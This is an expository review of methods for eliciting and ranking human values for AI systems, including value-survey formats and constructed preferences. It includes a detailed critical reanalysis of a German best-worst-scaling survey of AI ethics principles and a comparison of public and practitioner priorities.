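# Eliciting and Ranking Human Values for AI Decision-Making

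## What it means to elicit and rank values

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value, and how much, by asking them questions or observing what they choose. Economists, psychologists and survey researchers developed most of its methods before AI researchers took an interest. AI researchers need these methods because an AI system that makes decisions about people, or helps someone else make them, will treat some considerations as more important than others, even if nobody deliberately chose the order. Researchers who want to base that order on more than the designers' hunches ask other people which considerations matter most. They usually report the answers as a ranking, which orders values from most to least important, or as weights, which are numbers for how much each value counts.

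A company that uses software to screen job applications may want to check whether the software disadvantages an ethnic group. A common check takes the share of applicants from one group who get an interview and subtracts the share from another. This requires knowing each applicant's ethnicity, which some applicants would rather not share with an employer. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) describe the legal difficulty in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of hiring systems to examine them for bias, while the EU's data protection regulation prohibits processing data such as ethnicity by default. The AI Act makes an exception for bias checks under strict safeguards. Consent is a shaky basis for collecting the data because a person who wants the job cannot easily refuse the employer.

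Published principles for AI are little help in ranking values. Most sets endorse both fairness and privacy, so a company that consults them learns only that it should care about both. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, attribute this problem to how general the principles are, which also makes them easy to endorse. Everyone can endorse "fairness" while disagreeing about what is fair, and people who agree on the meaning may still differ on how much privacy they would give up for it. Whittlestone and colleagues want the field to study tensions instead, which they define as conflicts between important values or goals where achieving one appears to require giving up the other.

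The word "appears" matters because some tensions come from present technology and may dissolve. Hiring is partly such a case. He and colleagues describe a technique called multi-party computation, in which a trusted third party takes an applicant's coded ethnicity, say 3, and a secret random number, say 41, and produces two masked numbers, 44 and −38. The company holds one and the third party keeps the other. Neither number reveals anything alone, but their average is 3, and the two parties can jointly compute group interview rates without unmasking anybody. This eases the conflict a good deal but does not remove it, since applicants must still give their data to the third party. Whittlestone and colleagues argue that where a strict trade-off remains, someone has to choose, and the choice needs extensive public engagement. They also doubt that weighing costs and benefits can settle it, because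 the numbers often rest on unstated value judgments.

### Values, preferences, attributes and decision rules

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers in the field, found many that used "values" interchangeably with "preferences" and "intentions". The differences between these terms affect what researchers can claim a survey has measured.

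The psychologist Shalom Schwartz gives the most widely used definition of values. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023), he defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Fairness and privacy both fit this definition. Someone who values privacy, for example, cares about it both when applying for a job and at the doctor's.

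A preference is narrower than a value because it compares particular options. For example, an applicant might prefer a hiring process that asks for ethnicity and stores it with a research center to one that asks for nothing. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) write in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. Inferring a value from a preference is risky. Schwartz gives the example of a survey respondent who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the most important goal for the country. Most such respondents are probably tolerant, but one could be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

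An attribute is a feature of an option or a case that may be relevant to the decision. In the hiring example, the attributes include the type of information the company collects, where it stores the data and which body runs the check. One attribute can affect several values, since asking for more data reduces privacy but may also improve the fairness check. A decision rule is the complete policy by which a system turns each possible case into a decision. "Invite every applicant to state their ethnicity after the hiring round has closed, and attach no penalty to refusal" is much closer to a decision rule than "Fairness matters more than privacy", which only ranks two values. Two people with the same values could still disagree about whether to adopt it.

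### The steps of a study

Studies of people's values for AI follow similar steps, most of which appear in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022). Researchers first list candidate values for respondents to judge. Jakesch and colleagues took twelve from published AI ethics guidelines. This choice limits the results, because a value missing from the list cannot rank first. The researchers then describe a situation, such as a bank using a program to predict which loan applicants will repay, and ask respondents questions about it.

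Researchers then score each answer. A rating is already a number, but choices between two values must be converted into scores. Researchers can count each value's wins or use a statistical method such as the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score and uses the scores to predict how often it wins. Next, they combine many people's answers into one result, which is called aggregation. This requires deciding who has standing, meaning whose values count at all. Finally, somebody uses the result, perhaps as background for a design team or as weights inside the system. Jakesch and colleagues favor the more modest use, arguing that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but cannot replace ethical reasoning.

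### Question formats

Jakesch and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from the Schwartz Value Survey, which psychologists have used in more than 60 countries. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the procedure. Respondents see 57 abstract terms, each with a short gloss, and first pick the most and least important as anchors. They then rate each term as a guiding principle in their own life, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") through 0 (not at all important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The items measure ten broad values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighboring values reflect similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as when pursuing personal success gets in the way of helping others.

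The AI version uses the same rating scale but not the theory behind it. Its values come from guidelines, and no circular model predicts which of them will conflict, so Jakesch and colleagues had to search the literature for known conflicts. They also asked respondents what matters in an AI system rather than what guides their own lives.

Rating each value separately is quick and lets a respondent call two values equally important. But nearly everything on a list of ethical values sounds good, so people give high ratings all round. They also differ in how they use the scale. Schwartz adjusts for each person's average rating, for instance by subtracting it from all their ratings. If fairness and privacy are the only two items, a respondent who rates them 7 and 5 then looks the same as one who rates them 4 and 2. That is the right result for a study of priorities, but the adjusted ratings can't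 show whether the second respondent cares less about both values.

Asking people to choose a few values, such as the five most important of twelve, stops them from endorsing every value. It shows which values they chose, but not how they would rank the values within the chosen or unchosen group. For example, a value that every respondent would have ranked sixth gets no votes.

In a pairwise comparison, respondents choose which of two options should have priority. This format is the closest to the decision a designer faces. One item in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues sets fairness against privacy because ensuring fairness might require collecting more sensitive data. Comparing every pair takes many questions. Twelve values make 66 pairs, and Jakesch and colleagues asked about five of them. A choice alone also doesn't show how close the decision was, and it can hide indecision, when respondents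 have no decisive answer because their priorities conflict or neither option matters more to them.

Ranking the whole list yields a complete order at once. The psychologist Milton Rokeach made this the classic method by asking people to rank two sets of 18 values. But a full ranking may produce distinctions that respondents do not really make, since they have to put one value fourth and another fifth even if they consider both equally important.

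In *Measuring Value Choices*, Jacoby (2011) tested whether people's rankings of values agree with their pairwise choices. American adults saw five political values (freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order) in ten sets of three, and picked the most and least important in each set. The design is related to best-worst scaling, in which respondents also pick the most and least important items from a series of small sets. Every pair appeared in three sets, so each respondent compared each pair three times. Jacoby treats an answer as the value's importance to the person plus random error, so the order of two nearly tied values should change from one set to the next.

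Of the 812 people who finished, none was consistent across all ten pairs, although 83.5% were consistent on at least five. For about 70%, the majority choices were transitive, meaning that if freedom beat equality and equality beat social order, freedom also beat social order. No ranking can represent choices that aren't transitive. In the second round, held after the election, 652 people ranked the same five values directly. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70, but for about 12% it was negative. Jacoby concludes, with reservations, that rankings are valid. That seems fair for describing the group, but a single respondent's ranking is a noisier measurement than it looks.

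### Rankings and weights, stated and inferred

A ranking doesn't show how much more one value matters than another, and a decision may depend on that. Suppose two people both rank fairness above privacy, and a proposed data collection would raise fairness by 3 points on some scale while lowering privacy by 5. One person gives fairness a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, so the proposal scores 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, a clear gain. The other person's weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so it scores 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 5 = −0.6, a loss. The two people reach opposite verdicts even though their rankings are the same. However, weights require a scale on which a point of fairness and a point of privacy each have a definite meaning. Rankings need no such scale, which is one reason to settle for them.

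Researchers can learn what people value, and how they rank those values, by asking them or by inferring it from their choices. *Elicitation of Preferences*, a volume that grew out of a Berkeley symposium, describes an old division between economists, who have mostly preferred to infer, and psychologists, who have mostly preferred to ask.

He and colleagues used two methods to study what 833 job seekers in Europe valued in a data-sharing scheme. First, participants ranked seven attributes of the scheme by importance. They also responded to simulated schemes in which the attributes varied, and the researchers worked out how much each attribute affected their willingness to take part, a technique called conjoint analysis. In the direct ranking, people put risks first, above all the type of information collected and the way the scheme protected it. In the simulated choices, the benefits mattered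 more, including the fairness goal and the payment. Requests for more data even made people more willing to share, which the researchers suggest may be because more data seemed to contribute more to fairness. The simulated choices don't necessarily reveal people's true priorities, since the schemes were hypothetical and no participant gave up any data by choosing one.

### Whether the values are there before the question

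Such a mismatch may mean that one of the methods was faulty, or that the participants had no settled priorities to find. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised the second possibility for value elicitation in general in his 1991 essay *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* He argued that disciplines differ in what they assume there is to elicit, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into an answer. The Schwartz Value Survey rests on a strong assumption, which Schwartz acknowledges, that people have consciously articulated values and can report them accurately. Schwartz's later questionnaires assume less, because they describe a person to whom something is important and ask how similar the respondent is to that person.

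If people do not know what they want, the procedure used to elicit their values may determine their answers. According to *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a question can confuse people, hint at a correct response, or make a vague opinion look clear and extreme.

The best-known evidence comes from gambling experiments, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, which Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference*. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 and otherwise lost 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for a minimum selling price, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic argues that naming a price draws attention to the amounts at stake, while choosing draws it to the odds. Economists who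 tried to eliminate the effect mostly failed. Two teams succeeded in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that surveys about AI don't have.

The answers people construct when asked about their values need not be arbitrary. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) describe a study in which people rated the seriousness of a death from each of 34 causes as a multiple of a standard loss to society, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. The multiples were almost the same, so the implied dollar values differed by a factor of 100. People evidently had views about which deaths were worse, and by what ratio, but no price in mind. Gregory and colleagues conclude that those who elicit such values should work as architects who help build a defensible answer, not as archaeologists who uncover one.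 *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI, using a language model to prompt users to reflect before they state what they want. However, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if preferences form during interaction with an AI system, the system helps produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Fischhoff's question to the training of language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model toward the answers human raters prefer. The paper separates raters' genuine preferences from preferences they form on the spot, responses with no opinion behind them, and measurement faults, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Consistency checks can expose some of these but not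 the last, since a rater may misread the question the same way every time. In experiments on existing rating data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that current practice treats noise as values. But inconsistent raters may also hold different values from consistent ones, in which case part of the shift could come from removing their views.

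## Ranking statements drawn from AI ethics guidelines: a survey of users in Germany

Many researchers who ask people to rank values for AI take their list from published AI ethics guidelines. Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, condensed 127 such documents into eleven short statements and asked people in Germany which mattered most and least. Human safety came first. Being told that a system uses AI came last, even though it falls under transparency, which more guidelines mention than any other value (or "principle", as they usually call it). The top and bottom of this ranking are fairly reliable, but the order in between depends a good deal on how the researchers built the list and worded the statements.

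### From guidelines to principles

The list began with Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). In *Artificial Intelligence*, they examined whether the many organizations writing AI guidelines agreed with each other. They searched web pages that collect links to guidelines, worked through Google results and followed up references, which yielded 84 documents in five languages. Companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18.

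One researcher tagged every relevant passage with a short label, or code. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then used the ethics literature to group these into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Each of the other six appeared in fewer than half of the documents: beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity.

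Fernholz and colleagues repeated the search for 2019 and 2020 and added 43 documents, for a total of 127. They looked for the codes Jobin and colleagues had already defined, so they could find different frequencies but were unlikely to find a twelfth principle. They also searched academic databases, keeping 26 studies from 24,134 hits, and found nine more through references. They used these 35 studies mainly to word the survey statements and choose the scenarios. At one stage they had seven groups of statements, including trust and dignity, but they then cut these to the five principles that the 127 documents mention most: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

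### Whether frequency shows importance

That cut assumes that principles mentioned in many guidelines are important. Jobin and colleagues were more careful, taking the frequent calls for transparency and justice as a sign of an emerging moral priority but concluding that the guidelines leave it unclear which principles should come first.

There are several reasons to doubt the assumption. A document counts once for a principle whether it gives that principle a sentence or a chapter. The documents are also not all independent, since the 84 include three reports by the AI Now Institute, a research center, and two versions of the same guidelines from the engineering association IEEE. Organizations in the United States and Britain issued 34 of the documents, while African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies.

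The grouping of codes also affects how many documents count toward each principle. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under transparency if it used any of eight terms, including "explainability", "communication" and "disclosure". Justice and fairness covered even more terms, from "diversity" to "redress", while trust and dignity had only one code each. A broadly defined principle will turn up in more documents than a narrow one, whatever the authors cared about most.

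Guidelines may also mention transparency often because it helps achieve other goals. Jobin and colleagues cite the view that transparency is a condition that helps or hinders ethical principles rather than a principle itself. For example, an explanation of a loan decision lets the applicant check whether the decision was fair. If so, guideline writers with quite different concerns would all have reason to mention transparency, and people asked what matters most might still choose fairness.

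Frequencies can also change quickly. Trust appeared in 33% of the 84 documents from the original review and in 79% of the 43 newer ones. Privacy appeared in 19 more documents than trust in the original review, but in only one more among the newer documents (81%).

Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, compared guidelines from public bodies, experts and companies. They object to choosing "primary principles" by frequency, which they found excludes many contested principles. This is a serious problem for a study of priorities, because designers most need to know what people think about the contested principles.

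Larger reviews give more reliable counts of how often guidelines mention each principle, but these counts don't measure how important the principles are. The Council of Europe (2020) published a review of 116 documents that found growing agreement on the same five principles, though no principle appeared in every document. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents.

A better test is to ask people about all eleven principles. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each person made 11 choices between two imaginary AI systems, each with four of the principles as features. From these, the researchers estimated how much each principle added to a system's appeal relative to solidarity, which was set at zero. Privacy added the most (0.23), followed by justice and fairness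 (0.18), transparency (0.16), trust (0.15), non-maleficence (0.14) and responsibility (0.12).

Counting how often guidelines mention each principle seems a fair way to get a rough shortlist but a poor way to order it. The correlation between the respondents' ranking and the ranking by mentions in the original 84 documents is about 0.7, and four of the five most-mentioned principles are among the five that respondents valued most. Sustainability and solidarity are near the bottom of both lists. But privacy, fifth in the guidelines, came first among respondents, who also valued trust, which Fernholz and colleagues dropped, as highly as two of the principles that were kept.

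### From five principles to eleven statements

Fernholz and colleagues wrote plain statements for users to rank, because few people could rank "non-maleficence" without an explanation. They collected requirements from the literature, grouped them by principle, merged similar ones into candidate statements, and then shortened the statements.

Shortening the statements changed their content. For transparency, one candidate statement covered understandable decision criteria, openness about personal data, and user control over that data. The final statement kept only the understandable decisions, and control over data became part of the privacy statement. For responsibility, a candidate statement covered both human control over a system's decisions and clear accountability for everyone who builds the system. In the final version, vendors and implementers bear the consequences of mistakes, and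 human control became a separate statement.

The eleven statements cover only five of the eleven principles in the guidelines. Four statements concern transparency, three responsibility, two non-maleficence, one fairness and one privacy. None covers beneficence, autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity or solidarity, so the survey cannot show how people would have ranked those principles.

### The scenarios and the respondents

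Fernholz and colleagues tested the questionnaire on a few people and interviewed them about it, then ran the survey online in two periods in 2021. Participants first read a brief explanation of how AI algorithms work. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios: software that helps select job applicants, software that predicts crime for the police, fully driverless cars, or delivery robots in hospitals. All four groups judged the same eleven statements.

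Of the 457 people who started, 225 finished: 46 in the hiring group, 57 in policing, 69 in cars and 53 in hospitals. The paper does not give the number who started in each group, so we cannot tell whether one scenario led more people to drop out than another.

The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Facebook and university networks, mainly at Humboldt University of Berlin. More than 70% of the respondents were between 18 and 39, and 57% were students, so the ranking describes a group of mostly young, educated people in Germany. Fernholz and colleagues acknowledge this but also see an advantage in it, since young people use technology heavily and so can be expected to have considered views. That argument may hold for chatbots, but it is less convincing for predictive policing or hospital robots, where the people most affected are not necessarily young or keen on technology.

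### How best-worst scaling works

Fernholz and colleagues used best-worst scaling so that people could not call every principle important. Respondents picked the most and the least important statement from each set of five. Suppose a set contains human safety, fairness, privacy, audits and disclosure that AI is in use, and a respondent picks safety as most important and disclosure as least. Those two picks show which statement ranks higher in seven of the ten possible pairs. Safety ranks above the other four, and fairness, privacy and audits each rank above disclosure. Only the order among fairness, privacy and audits remains unknown.

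The way statements are grouped can affect how they rank. If privacy always appeared alongside safety and security, it would seldom rank first in its set, even if people cared about it a lot. Fernholz and colleagues prevented this with a balanced incomplete block design. A "block" is a set of statements, and "incomplete" means that no set contains every statement. The design is balanced because each statement appears equally often, and each pair of statements appears together equally often.

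Each respondent saw eleven sets of five statements, drawn from a list of eleven. Every statement appeared in five sets, and every pair of statements appeared together in two. These counts are consistent because a statement that appears five times, with four others each time, has 5 × 4 = 20 pairings, the same as two pairings with each of the ten other statements (2 × 10 = 20).

With the statements numbered from 1 to 11, the first published set contains 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8. Each later set adds one to every number in the set before it, going back to 1 after 11, so the second set is 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and there are eleven sets in all. Every pair of statements appears together in exactly two sets, because the gaps between the five starting numbers, counted around a circle of eleven, include every possible distance exactly twice. The survey software shuffled the sets and the statements within them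 so that no statement could benefit from always coming first.

A respondent therefore answered 22 questions, two for each set. Comparing all 55 pairs directly would have taken 55.

### The scores

The simplest score for a statement is the number of times people picked it as most important, minus the number of times they picked it as least important. Dividing by the number of times it appeared gives an average between −1 and 1. Each of the 225 respondents saw every statement five times, so each statement appeared 1,125 times. Human safety got 373 "most" picks and 56 "least" picks, so its average is (373 − 56) / 1,125 = 0.28. Disclosure got (64 − 652) / 1,125 = −0.52.

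| Statement (shortened) | Principle | Most | Least | Average score | Square-root score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects human safety | Non-maleficence | 373 | 56 | 0.28 | 2.57 |
| Secure against attacks and unauthorized use | Non-maleficence | 315 | 44 | 0.24 | 2.66 |
| Fair and free of discrimination | Justice and fairness | 261 | 141 | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| Audits to find and limit errors | Responsibility | 191 | 150 | 0.04 | 1.13 |
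| Traceable errors, clear accountability | Transparency | 186 | 155 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
| Correct and complete training data and decision process | Transparency | 201 | 209 | −0.01 | 0.98 |
| Respects privacy, with control over personal data | Privacy | 134 | 143 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Human control over carrying out decisions | Responsibility | 224 | 255 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Understandable decision-making | Transparency | 140 | 291 | −0.13 | 0.69 |
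| Vendors and implementers answer for mistakes | Responsibility | 118 | 286 | −0.15 | 0.64 |
| Users know that AI is in use | Transparency | 64 | 652 | −0.52 | 0.31 |

These scores are relative because each set forces one "most" and one "least" pick. A respondent who cares deeply about all eleven statements still has to reject some of them. A negative score means a statement did worse than the alternatives, not that people consider it unimportant. Fernholz and colleagues go too far when they write that respondents do not seem bothered about whether they know AI is in use. People may well want to know, but want the other ten things more. They had also just read in a scenario that AI was in use, which may have made disclosure seem already taken care of.

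Privacy and human control also have nearly the same average score, even though the patterns of picks behind them are quite different. People chose privacy as neither "most" nor "least" in about three quarters of its appearances. Human control divided people more, with 224 "most" picks, far more than privacy got, and 255 "least" picks.

As a check, Fernholz and colleagues also computed the square root of the "most" count divided by the "least" count plus 0.5, which prevents division by zero. Safety scores √(373/56.5) = 2.57 and security √(315/44.5) = 2.66, so the top two swap places. Safety ranks first under subtraction because it has 58 more "most" picks, but division gives more weight to small differences in the "least" counts, where security has 44 and safety 56. With four fewer "least" picks, safety would have ranked first under both methods. The two are best treated as tied, and the paper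 is inconsistent, placing safety first in some tables and security first in another.

Fernholz and colleagues convert the square roots into percentages of the top score, which gives fairness 51% and privacy 36%. These percentages only reflect how often this sample picked each statement over the others on this list, and a different list would change them. They aren't weights that a designer could use to decide how much security to give up for a given gain in fairness.

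### Missing answers

If all 225 people had answered all 11 questions, there would be 2,475 "most important" picks and 2,475 "least important" picks. The published counts add up to 2,207 and 2,382, so 268 "most" picks and 93 "least" picks are missing. The paper does not explain the gaps, though it describes all 225 people as having completed the survey in full and lists missing answers among the errors the researchers wanted to avoid. Perhaps some people could name the least important statement but not the most important one. A tallying error could also have caused the gaps.

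If the picks are missing because respondents skipped questions, disclosure would still rank last. Even if all 268 missing "most" picks belonged to disclosure and all 93 missing "least" picks belonged to vendor liability, the next statement up, disclosure's total would rise from −588 to only −320, while vendor liability's would fall from −168 to −261. No other adjacent statements in the ranking are as far apart as these two. If the missing answers were spread evenly, the top three would probably keep their ranks, but ranks four to eight are so close that a few dozen picks could reorder them.

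Fernholz and colleagues also announce a regression analysis and a measure of how far respondents agreed, but report neither result. The agreement measure would have been useful because a group ranking can hide the people who would rank the statements differently. When Carroll and colleagues grouped their respondents by pattern of choices, the largest group, 47%, showed no clear preference for any principle except responsibility.

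### Differences between the scenarios

Safety and security took the first two places in every scenario. Disclosure ranked last by average score in all four, although the square-root method placed vendor liability below it in the hiring scenario. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the list.

| Statement (shortened) | Hiring | Policing | Cars | Hospitals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
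| Fairness | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Audits | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Traceable errors | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Correct data | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Privacy | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Human control | 5 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Understandable decisions | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Vendor liability | 10 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

Many of these changes in rank could be due to chance. In a group of 46, the average score of a mid-ranked statement has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of at least 0.03. In the full sample, the scores of the statements ranked fourth to eighth all lie within about 0.06 of each other. The drop in audits from fourth to seventh in hiring is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

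Two shifts look more substantial. In hiring, people picked privacy as most important nearly three times as often as least important, while in the other scenarios "least" picks outnumbered "most" picks. By the square-root method, privacy even comes second in hiring. This makes sense, since hiring software works on applicants' personal details. (Fernholz and colleagues state in their discussion that privacy also mattered far more than usual in policing, but their own tables show the opposite.)

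Human control, by contrast, got only about two "most" picks for every five "least" picks for driverless cars, while elsewhere the two were about equal or "most" was ahead. A car that needs a person to approve each decision is hardly driverless, so respondents may have thought the requirement pointless for these cars without objecting to human control in general.

The overall ranking hides differences between the scenarios. Human control ranks fourth or fifth in three of the four scenarios but eighth overall, because the car group, which was the largest, rated it low. A designer of hiring software who relied on the overall ranking would put human control below privacy, traceability and correct data, while the hiring group put it above two of those three. Fernholz and colleagues call for attention to context, and their figures for these two statements support that.

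### How splitting and wording affect the result

The ranking can be used to argue that people care more about privacy than transparency, or the reverse, because transparency has four statements and privacy has one.

| Principle | Statements | Share of all "most" picks | Mean of average scores | Rank of best statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 2 | 31% | 0.26 | 1 |
| Transparency | 4 | 27% | −0.16 | 5 |
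| Responsibility | 3 | 24% | −0.05 | 4 |
| Justice and fairness | 1 | 12% | 0.11 | 3 |
| Privacy | 1 | 6% | −0.01 | 7 |

The order of transparency and privacy depends on how the principles are ranked. Transparency comes second and privacy last by share of "most" picks, but transparency had four times as many chances to be picked. Privacy comes third and transparency last by mean score, largely because of the disclosure statement. Transparency is ahead again when each principle is ranked by its best statement. None of these methods is clearly the right one, so the survey supports claims about statements much better than claims about principles.

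How the statements are sorted under principles is also debatable. Fernholz and colleagues place traceable errors and clear accountability under transparency, while Jobin and colleagues counted accountability as part of responsibility. Jobin and colleagues also found guidelines that discuss complete data as a way to prevent bias, which belongs to fairness. If the statements on accountability and complete data were moved to those principles, transparency would keep only understandable decisions and disclosure, and its mean would fall from −0.16 to −0.33 with the same survey answers.

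This is hard to avoid, because each principle covers many requirements. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, another review, keeps the eleven principles but divides each into subcategories. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they surveyed 132 Australian students about classroom software that tracks attention or emotions. They wrote three specific concerns for each of six principles and checked whether students who worried about one also worried about the other two. Students largely did for privacy, but the link was weaker for the benefit to learning, because two of the items were about missing out on the software and the third was about being badly served by it. The researchers therefore reported those items separately. The four transparency statements in the German survey ranked fifth,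 sixth, ninth and eleventh, which suggests that they don't measure a single thing either.

One remedy is to give each principle exactly one statement. Han and colleagues did this in a second task, where students compared six broad statements in all 15 possible pairs and ranked autonomy and privacy highest. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) describes a German survey about software to detect tax fraud. Each of eight descriptions of the software had one yes-or-no entry for each of seven principles, and each principle was present in exactly four descriptions. Respondents gave the principles roughly equal importance overall. Using equal numbers of statements removes the arithmetic problem, but the ranking then depends on how each principle's one statement is worded.

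Privacy ranked first in the survey by Carroll and colleagues, including among the 228 German respondents, but seventh in the survey by Fernholz and colleagues. The contexts differed, and medical care, bank loans and education all involve sensitive personal data, but the wording differed too. Carroll and colleagues described privacy partly as keeping user data secure. Fernholz and colleagues had a separate statement about security, which they counted as non-maleficence and which ranked second. Some of the people who chose it may have been thinking of stolen data. The two samples could therefore have had similar concerns and still ranked "privacy" very differently.

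The human safety statement has a similar problem. It ranked second even for hiring software, which is unlikely to injure anyone. The statement says that an AI system should not harm people, and Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines use "harm" mainly to mean discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury. Someone who fears discrimination in hiring could therefore choose this broad statement over a narrower one that expresses the same worry.

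Han and colleagues list hiding the use of AI as a threat to autonomy, a principle their students ranked at the top, while Fernholz and colleagues treat disclosure as transparency. The students ranked a broader statement about having a choice over the technology, so their ranking does not prove that they would have rated disclosure highly. But someone who read only the names of the principles might conclude that the two groups had opposite views on being told when AI is used.

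Responsibility may be another case. Fernholz and colleagues report that it ranked first in an earlier study, *Relevance of Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (Rothenberger, Fabian and Arunov, 2019), which combined rankings from experts and an online survey. In the German survey, vendor liability ranked tenth. Fernholz and colleagues suggest that people disagree about who should be responsible. Their statement holds vendors and implementers responsible, so respondents who wanted someone to answer for mistakes, but not necessarily those groups, had no statement to choose.

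In their limitations section, Fernholz and colleagues mention the small, mostly German sample, the difficulty of searching for guidelines systematically, and the care they took to make the statements independent of each other. They do not discuss the missing picks or the unequal number of statements per principle. Elsewhere in the paper, they wonder whether participants understood the point of the disclosure statement. They also recommend adding interviews and focus groups to surveys like theirs. An interviewer could ask people in the hiring group what harm they had in mind when they chose human safety.

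## Asking the public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners about the same values

Fernholz and colleagues surveyed one fairly uniform group, so they could not show whether the people who build AI systems have different priorities from everyone else. Jakesch and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions about twelve values to a census-matched sample of Americans, to AI practitioners, and to crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, such as labeling the data AI systems learn from. Practitioners rated most values as less important than the public did and picked fairness more often. The data support both differences, but they are fairly small, and how large they look depends on the survey question.

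### The questionnaire and the samples

The values came from the guideline review by Jobin and colleagues, with some changes. Jakesch and colleagues added performance, because AI researchers use it to compare models and decide what to deploy, and dropped trust, which seemed too general. They wrote a short explanation of each value and tested the explanations in four pilot studies with 320 crowdworkers. Participants struggled with "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the team replaced these terms with "safety" and "social good". The change to "safety" altered the meaning a little, because its explanation covers physical, emotional and psychological harm but also includes reliable performance, which overlaps with the performance value.

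Two more pilots narrowed 25 everyday uses of AI to four scenarios that people understood well. In the two with serious consequences, a clinic predicts diseases and adjusts treatment plans, and a bank predicts repayment and rejects loan applications. In the other two, a marketing company chooses which ads to show and a streaming service recommends movies.

Participants first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems in general. They then rated seven of the values for a particular scenario on a five-point scale. Finally, they read that two values might conflict and said which one the developers should prioritize, or answered "undecided". Everyone saw all four scenarios but rated each value, and judged each conflict, in only one of them. This kept the survey short (crowdworkers took about eight minutes), but it means that answers about the same value or conflict in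 the clinic and the bank came from different people.

The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 people to match the US census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 came from the crowdwork platform Clickworker. The 175 AI practitioners came from an open call on Twitter (156) and mailing lists at a large technology company (19). Each scenario included a comprehension question, and Jakesch and colleagues removed everyone who failed more than one of the four. That left 516 members of the public (a loss of 31%), 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners (losses of about 20% each). If some kinds of people failed more often than others, the remaining 516 match the census less well than the original 743.

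### What the groups answered

| Task | Public | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Pick five of twelve values | Safety first, with 76%; performance, privacy and accountability each above 60% | Picks more spread out, with more for fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity |
| Rate values in a scenario | High ratings for nearly everything | Slightly lower ratings for most values |
| Resolve a conflict | Privacy over performance and fairness; safety over autonomy and transparency; almost evenly split between performance and fairness | The same, but more often fairness over performance |

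The values that the public and AI practitioners pick most often overlap a good deal, although the details differ and Jakesch and colleagues conclude that practitioners emphasize a different set. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025), which compares the published results with language models' answers, shows that safety, privacy, accountability and transparency are among the five most common picks in both groups. The fifth is performance for the public and fairness for practitioners.

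The practitioners' top five values are also the five principles that AI ethics guidelines mention most. Practitioners may have absorbed the guidelines, or people like them may have written the guidelines. Performance was on the list only because Jakesch and colleagues added it. If they had kept to the guidelines, the two groups' top fives might well have been identical.

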